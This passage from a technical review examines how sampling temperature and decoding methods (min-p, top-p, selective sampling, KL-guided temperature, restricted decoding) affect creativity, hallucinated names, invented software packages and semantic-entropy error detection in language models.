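| Solati Dehkordi and Lampos | 4.02 | 3.87 |
| DDPO | 1.79 | 2.95 |

The retrained model led by 10.5% on the automatic measure of variety, but by 31% in the human ratings. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that people may give less credit for variety when the stories are poor. If so, a temperature high enough to damage the prose would be less useful even for fiction.

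### Do creativity and hallucination share a mechanism?

In the arguments so far, variety and error are two results of the same random draw. Glazer, Orgad and colleagues argue in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (November 2026) that the two are also linked inside the network. They changed the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B while leaving the decoding settings alone.

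In one experiment, researchers disabled small parts of each network one at a time by replacing a part's output with its average value. They ranked the parts by how much disabling each one reduced creativity in story writing, then repeated the procedure with the top ten on two sets of factual questions. Disabling some of these parts improved accuracy more than disabling almost any of 200 randomly chosen parts. With one part disabled, for example, Llama correctly named Jane Horrocks, instead of Kate Moss, as the actor who played Bubble in *Absolutely Fabulous*.

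The other main experiment used steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity as it writes. Glazer and colleagues found the pattern by comparing the activity behind creative and conventional stories that used the same cue words. Steering one model strongly towards creativity cut its trivia accuracy from 50.2% to 44.0%, while steering it away from creativity raised accuracy to 54.2%. The other model's accuracy fell from 45.0% to 33.8% when steered towards creativity and rose to 50.0% when steered away.

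They also derived a pattern for hallucination by comparing wrong answers with right ones. Its cosine similarity to the creativity pattern was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. A control pattern for positive or negative sentiment had similarities between −0.46 and −0.07 with the other two patterns.

These interventions are better evidence of a causal link than a correlation between creative and false output would be. They do not show that temperature acts through the same mechanism, because Glazer and colleagues did not vary it in the experiment. The results suggest that a model can become more inventive and less accurate with no change in temperature, so greedy decoding would not remove the problem.

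The shared pattern may also come from a general push away from the obvious, which is a simpler explanation than creativity. The creative prompts told the models to avoid the obvious storyline, such as a visit to a petrol station for the words "petrol", "diesel" and "pump". The right answer to a trivia question is often the obvious one, so the same push would make stories more surprising and trivia answers less accurate, without any special link to invention. The experiments also count every wrong answer as a hallucination, even when it names a real person such as Kate Moss, so they do not measure how often the models made up names.

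Glazer and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is a structural property of current models. They acknowledge testing only two models of similar size, on short factual questions and mainly on creative writing. They also cite Banerjee and others, who found that methods for reducing hallucination affect creativity unevenly and sometimes in opposite directions, and Yang and others, who found that the relationship depends on the task.

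Tan and colleagues' results are also evidence against treating variety and error as the same thing, although they were not responding to Glazer and colleagues. They argue that if semantic entropy in open-ended tasks mainly reflected error, more varied models and solutions would have done clearly worse, and they did not. Both findings can be true because the tasks differed. Glazer and colleagues measured accuracy on questions with one right answer, where choosing a less probable answer is usually a mistake, while Tan and colleagues used tasks with many acceptable answers.

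A more radical view is that false statements can be useful in themselves. *Can Hallucinations Help?* reports that models often predicted the properties of molecules better when the prompt included another model's largely inaccurate description. Falcon3-Mamba-7B showed the largest advantage over accurate database entries, scoring 45.5% with those entries and 53.7% with GPT-4o's descriptions. Random guessing scores 50% on this measure, so the model went from slightly worse than guessing to slightly better. Inaccurate descriptions raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 41.7% to as much as 57.5%, but the database entries raised it to 64.1%.

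## Ways to get variety without hallucinated entities

A travel writer may want ten descriptions of a hotel in different words, but all ten should use the hotel's real name. Raising the temperature for the whole answer varies the wording but also makes a wrong name more likely. Other methods control where the randomness enters. Some remove improbable tokens before sampling or lower the temperature where errors are more likely. Others allow names only from a list, or generate random answers only to check the answer the user sees.

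### Removing improbable names before the draw

Truncation sampling allows randomness only among tokens to which the model assigns a fairly high probability. Suppose a model must name a novel's author and has six single-token candidates. The table shows each candidate's chance of selection at T=1.5 with a top-p of 0.9 or a min-p of 0.1. These chances depend on whether the software applies the temperature or the filter first.

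| Name | T=1, no filter | T=1.5, no filter | Top-p, temperature first | Min-p, temperature first | Top-p, filter first | Min-p, filter first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right name | 85% | 66.0% | 71.6% | 76.9% | 85.4% | 100% |
| Wrong name A | 6% | 11.3% | 12.2% | 13.1% | 14.6% | removed |
| Wrong name B | 4% | 8.6% | 9.3% | 10.0% | removed | removed |
| Wrong name C | 2.5% | 6.3% | 6.8% | removed | removed | removed |
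| Wrong name D | 1.5% | 4.5% | removed | removed | removed | removed |
| Wrong name E | 1% | 3.4% | removed | removed | removed | removed |

If the sampler applies temperature before the filter, top-p keeps A, B and C along with the right name to reach 90%. Min-p removes every name below 6.6%, a tenth of the leading name's 66%, which narrowly excludes C. If the sampler filters first, both cut-offs use the T=1 probabilities. Top-p then keeps only the right name and A, and min-p removes every wrong name because none reaches its 8.5% threshold.

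With the same min-p and temperature, one user could therefore see a wrong name 23% of the time and another could never see one. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) notes that llama.cpp, a program for running open-weight models, by default filters tokens before applying the temperature.

When the temperature comes first, min-p becomes more permissive as the temperature rises. If b is the min-p setting, a token survives when

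pᵢ / p_max ≥ b^T

where both probabilities are those at T=1. With b=0.1, a token needs 10% of the leading token's probability at T=1, 3.2% at T=1.5 and only 1% at T=2.

Min-p can work well up to a certain temperature and then fail suddenly. The unsure model described earlier gave the right name a 60% chance and forty wrong names 1% each. At T=1.5, a min-p of 0.1 removes all forty wrong names, while a top-p of 0.9 still leaves a 70% chance of a wrong name. But at about T=1.78, all forty pass the min-p filter, and the chance of a wrong name jumps from zero to 80%.

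Truncation can also remove the right name. The confidently wrong model gave one wrong name a probability of 70% and the right name 5%. At T=1, a min-p of 0.1 leaves only the wrong name, because truncation uses only the model's probabilities, not which name is true.

Some filters keep the same tokens at every temperature. Top-k does so because temperature never changes the order of the candidates. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) proposes cutting the list where the sorted scores drop sharply, which is also independent of temperature. In its demonstration with Llama-3-8B, top-p and min-p admit more poor tokens as the temperature rises, even after the words "The capital of France is". But a fixed filter can still keep wrong names, and these become more likely as the temperature rises. If it kept only the right author and the wrong name A, the chance of A would be 14.6% at T=1.5 and would approach 50%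 at very high temperatures.

### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) introduced min-p in *Turning Up the Heat* to keep text creative and coherent at high temperatures. In one example, the model completes a sentence about the dispersion of light in a rainbow. At T=3, it has a 38.2% chance of choosing the word "light" with top-p and an 80.9% chance with min-p. They also tested Mistral 7B on GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions) and GSM8K (school maths problems).

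| Temperature | GPQA, top-p | GPQA, min-p | GSM8K, top-p | GSM8K, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.0% | 29.2% | 36.1% | 35.2% |
| 1 | 25.0% | 25.9% | 27.7% | 30.9% |
| 1.5 | 24.8% | 28.1% | 0.7% | 18.4% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 26.3% | 0% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 24.6% | 0% | 0% |

GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing scores 25%. The high min-p scores at T=2 and T=3 show that the model still produced usable answers, but they don't show that it knew the facts. GSM8K is more informative because guessing rarely works on it. Min-p clearly slowed the decline in GSM8K accuracy, but accuracy still fell by nearly half between T=0.7 and T=1.5.

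Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the evidence for min-p and concluded that it improves neither quality nor diversity, nor the trade-off between them. Their first objection is that the original manuscript compared human ratings of min-p stories only with those for top-p, and left out a third of the scores, which were for sampling with no filter. At T=1, in the setting meant to produce diverse stories, the average quality scores out of 10 were 8.02 for min-p, 7.96 for no filter and 7.67 for top-p.

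Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 separate tests on the ratings, comparing min-p with two other samplers on two measures at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five tests, but after a correction for the number of tests, only its advantage in quality over sampling with no filter at T=3 remained significant. Nguyen and colleagues had pooled all the conditions, including one with a top-p of 0.1, which leaves very little variety.

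In response, Nguyen and colleagues ran a second human study with different stories, settings and instructions. They also applied the temperature before filtering instead of after, which can considerably change which tokens survive. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, min-p led mainly in conditions where every sampler scored lower than in other conditions. A user who wanted the best stories would not choose those conditions.

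Schaeffer and colleagues also tested nine models on GSM8K, most of them in both base and instruction-tuned versions, at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. They tried six settings for each filter and compared the samplers' best scores over equal numbers of settings. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. When they repeated the test with a different prompt format, min-p did better on two of 12 models.

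The two sets of GSM8K results can both be right. Nguyen and colleagues held the temperature fixed and found that min-p limits the drop in scores at high temperatures, while Schaeffer and colleagues tuned the temperature for each sampler and found that min-p does not raise the best achievable score. Min-p is therefore useful mainly when there is another reason to use a high temperature. Neither group counted hallucinated entities, and in the package experiments by Spracklen and colleagues, truncation did not reduce the share of invented names.

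### Choosing between sampling and the top token

Truncation applies the same rule at every token. A better method might sample freely when choosing an adjective and take the most probable token when writing a name. But it is hard to tell where sampling is risky, because the shape of the distribution is not a reliable guide.

Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, use the consequences of each choice to find those points. They define the sampling risk of the text so far, x, as

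risk(x) = R(x) − E[R(x, v)]

where v is a randomly drawn next token and E is the average over possible draws. R is 1 if greedy decoding from that point leads to the right final answer, and 0 otherwise. If greedy decoding would succeed but 30% of random draws would lead to a wrong answer, the risk is 0.3.

In one maths problem, a model states the price of a pair of football boots partway through its working. The most probable token, 20, leads to the correct total of 115, while sampling 30 leads to a total of 105. Elsewhere in the same answer, a different word might change only the phrasing.

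Calculating the risk this way is too slow for everyday use, so the researchers trained a classifier to predict it:

1. Collect problems that the model solves correctly with greedy decoding.
2. At each of up to 300 positions in a solution, try several of the most probable next tokens.
3. Finish each version greedily and check the final answer.
4. Train a simple classifier to predict the risk from the model's internal activity at that position.

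When the model later writes an answer, it uses greedy decoding at positions the classifier flags as risky and min-p sampling elsewhere. Troshin and colleagues call this selective sampling. They tested it with Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of maths problems, scoring accuracy and diversity together across temperatures.

| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic | Minerva Prealgebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
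| Temperature set by the spread of probabilities | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Min-p | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Selective sampling | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

The gain over min-p was small at temperatures up to 0.5 and larger above that. At T=1, the classifier apparently chose greedy decoding for about 2% of tokens on GSM8K and 37% on Minerva, so only a few tokens needed it on the easier GSM8K problems.

The method has an important weakness with names. Its training examples include only problems that greedy decoding gets right, so the classifier learns where sampling can spoil a good answer but not where the most probable name is wrong. Switching to greedy decoding there would produce the wrong name every time. The classifier is also only 85% accurate on Minerva, and each model needs its own.

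Troshin and colleagues focused on maths because software can check the final answers. A package registry could similarly check package names, but they did not test that. Their diversity score counts distinct word sequences in correct solutions, so it may reflect new phrasing more than new methods.

### Lowering the temperature where the source matters

In tasks grounded in a document, a sampler can lower the temperature at tokens that depend on the document. *KL-Divergence Guided Temperature Sampling* (Chang, Reitter and colleagues, 2023) finds these tokens by having the model predict each token twice, once with the source document and once without it. The method lowers the temperature when the two predictions differ greatly, because a large difference means the document matters at that point.

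The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the difference:

KL = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of token i with the document and qᵢ is its probability without it. Chang, Cohen and Sung (2023), in *Characterizing Tradeoffs in Language Model Decoding with Informational Interpretations*, give the rule for the temperature as

T = 0.5^(KL/σ)

where σ controls how strongly the method reacts. If the document makes no difference, KL is 0 and T is 1. The temperature never rises above 1, so the variety comes from words that the document does not determine.

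Suppose a contract names the insurer of a shipment, and the model is choosing between that insurer and one wrong name. The right name has a probability of 90% with the contract in the prompt and 5% without it. The KL divergence between the two distributions is then 2.38. With σ=3, the temperature falls to 0.58 and the chance of the wrong name falls from 10% to 2.2%. With σ=1, the temperature falls to 0.19 and the chance of the wrong name to about 1 in 90,000.

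Chang, Reitter and colleagues report better results than top-k and top-p on summarization and conversational question answering. However, the formula gives little protection when the contract does not name an insurer. The model's predictions with and without the contract may then be similar, which keeps the temperature near 1 when the model is most likely to invent a name.

The method can also reinforce an error, because lowering the temperature favours whichever name is already most likely. Suppose that, even with the contract, the model gives 50% to an insurer from its training data and 40% to the one in the contract. The contract has raised the right name from 2% to 40%, so KL is fairly high and the method lowers the temperature, which makes the wrong name even more likely.

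Context-aware decoding, which Chang, Cohen and Sung analyse in the same framework, can correct this case. It multiplies each token's probability by (pᵢ/qᵢ)^λ, where λ sets the strength, which favours names that the document made more likely. If the remembered insurer had 80% without the contract and all other names together had 18%, setting λ to 1 would give the contract's insurer about 96%. But it would also boost a wrong name that the contract makes more likely, such as the seller's. Both methods also need more computation, since the model has to make two predictions for every token.

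### Allowing only listed names

Restricted decoding can make an unlisted name impossible. The list might contain every party to a contract or every package in a registry. When the answer reaches a place for a name, the software does the following:

1. It splits each allowed name into tokens and adds a marker for the end of the name.
2. It finds every token that could continue at least one allowed name.
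3. It sets the score of every other token to minus infinity.
4. It chooses among the remaining tokens and repeats the process until the name ends.

The third step, masking, sets the logit of each disallowed token to −∞. Since exp(−∞/T) is 0 for any positive T, a masked token can't be selected at any temperature. For example, if the list contains "pandas" but no name starting with "pandas-pro", the model can write "pandas" but must then end the name or continue it into another listed name. The text around the name can still use a high temperature.

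Masking one token at a time can distort the choice among listed names. Suppose a model gives the first token of name X a probability of 60% and the first token of name Y 40%. After X's first token, it favors an unlisted name and gives the rest of X only 1%. After Y's first token, it gives the rest of Y 90%. Y is therefore 60 times as likely as X under the model (36% against 0.6%), yet masking would produce X 60% of the time, because it blocks every continuation of X's first token except the rest of X. For a short list, the software can avoid this by calculating the probability of each complete name and using those probabilities to choose one.

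A listed name can still be wrong. If a model is asked for the insurer in a contract, it can pick the seller, who is on the list of parties but may not be the insurer. A package registry contains hundreds of thousands of packages that do not suit the task. Retrieval had a similar problem with skill names, as models often recommended a real but wrong skill. A malicious package that an attacker has already registered would also pass a check against the registry.

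The list therefore needs an option meaning "answer not present". If a contract has four parties and none is the insurer, a mask containing only their names forces a false answer every time. With the extra option, the model can avoid naming a party, but it may still select a false name. If it gives the option 60% and the four names 10% each, sampling at T=1 produces a false name 40% of the time, while taking the most probable option never does. The option does not help if the model assigns the highest probability to one of the parties.

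The list also has to be complete. If a registry copy is out of date, or the software that finds names in a contract misses one, the mask blocks a correct answer. Aliases cause the same problem unless the list includes them.

### Defences against invented packages

Djire and colleagues compared seven defences in the package study described earlier. None was a mask built from the registry, and they mention constrained decoding only as a way to enforce the syntax of code. Besides greedy decoding, they tested the following:

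- Retrieval puts information about five packages from the registry in the prompt.
- Self-Refine has the model review and revise its answer up to five times.
- Nudging takes a token from another model in the same family when the original model's top token has a probability below 40%.
- Contrastive decoding favours tokens that a stronger predictor rates more highly than a weaker one does.
- DoLa makes a similar comparison between late and early layers of the same network.
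- ALCD uses DoLa's comparison only where the model is uncertain.

The table shows the share of recommended packages that do not exist, averaged from the published rates for each model and language.

| Defence | All eight models | Without the two DeepSeek models | JavaScript, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (T=1) | 29.7% | 29.3% | 23.4% |
| Retrieval | 18.1% | 17.3% | 36.1% |
| Greedy decoding | 25.6% | 21.7% | 18.2% |
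| Self-Refine | 25.6% | 23.4% | 18.1% |
| Nudging | 26.5% | 17.1% | 18.5% |
| Contrastive decoding | 29.8% | 23.7% | 24.8% |
| ALCD | 33.8% | 25.2% | 29.3% |
| DoLa | 38.0% | 23.1% | 35.0% |

Retrieval had the best overall average. In Python, Ruby and Rust, it lowered the hallucination rate in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and language. The exception was Mistral 7B on Rust, where the rate rose from 18.6% to 20.8%. In JavaScript, however, retrieval raised the rate for seven of the eight models, including from 33.7% to 60.9% for Gemma 3 1B. Djire and colleagues suspect a problem with the JavaScript index or the way they searched it. Retrieval also constrains a model less than masking does, because the model can ignore or alter the names in its prompt but cannot write a name that the mask excludes.

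The DeepSeek models did much worse with most of the methods that change token selection. With DoLa, between 84% and 91% of the smaller model's packages were false, depending on the language. With those two models excluded from the average, nudging did about as well as retrieval. An average over eight models is therefore a poor guide to which defence suits a particular model.

Changing token selection also damaged some of the code. Nudging left syntax errors in 29% of the complete Rust programs written by DeepSeek 6.7B, while most models wrote almost entirely valid syntax with greedy decoding or ordinary sampling. When the prompt named a fabricated package, retrieval and Self-Refine did better than any method that only changed token selection, since changing token selection gives the model no information about whether the package exists.

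Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, combine token selection with a way to abstain. Their method gives each candidate token a score equal to

0.6 × similarity + 0.4 × probability

where similarity compares the model's internal state for the candidate with the average state for the tokens accepted so far. It removes candidates that score below 0.4, then scores longer passages and rewrites weak ones. If the final answer scores poorly for both factual support and coherence, the system returns "cannot answer".

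On seven question sets, Token-Guard raised Llama-3.1-8B's average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the right answer, from 28.3 to 51.0, while the best competing decoding method reached 34.7. But a token with a similarity of 0.67 passes the first check even if its probability is almost zero, and a wrong name related to the right subject may well have that similarity. F1 also does not measure how many of the remaining errors were invented names.

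### Using variation as a warning

Random answers can also help detect errors, as long as the user never relies on them. The model first answers at a temperature near 0. It then answers the same question several more times at a higher temperature, and software checks whether those answers agree.

The usual measure of agreement is semantic entropy, which the previous section introduced as a measure of variety. The software often groups answers by meaning, using a second model to test whether two answers imply each other. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, give the example of a question about the capital of Canada. If two of four answers name Toronto, one names Montreal and one names Vancouver, the entropy is 1.5 bits, and the user should distrust the answer. If every answer names Ottawa in different words, the entropy is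 0.

A wrong answer also has an entropy of 0 if the model repeats it every time. Li, Dai and Li had Llama-3-8B answer questions from the SQuAD reading test ten times each, and about 12% of its hallucinations were identical in all ten answers. *From Tokens to Semantics* groups answers by meaning rather than exact wording. Among questions that produced hallucinations, the share with all the answers in one group ranged from 39% for ambiguous trivia to 99% for financial summaries with similar fictional names.

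The 99% may partly reflect how the software grouped the summaries. It put summaries together if their embeddings were similar enough, so one with a wrong company name could join a group of correct ones. With GPT-5.4, ordinary semantic entropy scored 0.49 on the financial summaries, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. A version that used the degree of similarity instead of groups scored 0.75, so the grouping seems to have discarded useful differences between the summaries.

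Raising the temperature makes a model less likely to repeat the same error, but this helps only if it scatters wrong answers more than right ones. Suppose a model assigns a wrong name 95% probability at T=1 and a single rival 5%. The chance that ten answers all repeat the wrong name is 60% at T=1 and 27% at T=1.5. If the 95% name were right, the ten answers would disagree just as often, producing false alarms.

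*From Tokens to Semantics* tested a classifier that combines semantic entropy with token probabilities, and found that temperature had opposite effects on different sets of questions. On the ambiguous trivia, the classifier's detection score was highest at T=0.5 (0.70) and fell to 0.46 at T=1.2. On questions that require combining facts, it rose from 0.63 at T=0.5 to 0.71 at T=1.2. These scores are not for semantic entropy alone, and the exact figures are uncertain because each set had only about 200 questions.

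Other methods try to produce more informative variation without raising the temperature. *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling* (2025) penalizes continuations that repeat the meaning of earlier answers, which steers the model towards other answers. Li and colleagues retrained models on several wordings of each correct answer. After this training, the wording of answers generally became more varied, but their meaning did so mainly when the model was hallucinating.

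For Llama-3-8B, the retraining raised the detection score on trivia from 0.78 to between 0.81 and 0.82, depending on the method. For Qwen2.5-7B, the score rose from 0.73 to as much as 0.84, but ordinary retraining with one wording per answer raised it to 0.80, so much of the gain did not depend on training for variety. Users still received answers sampled at T=0.05, while the check used answers sampled at T=0.8.
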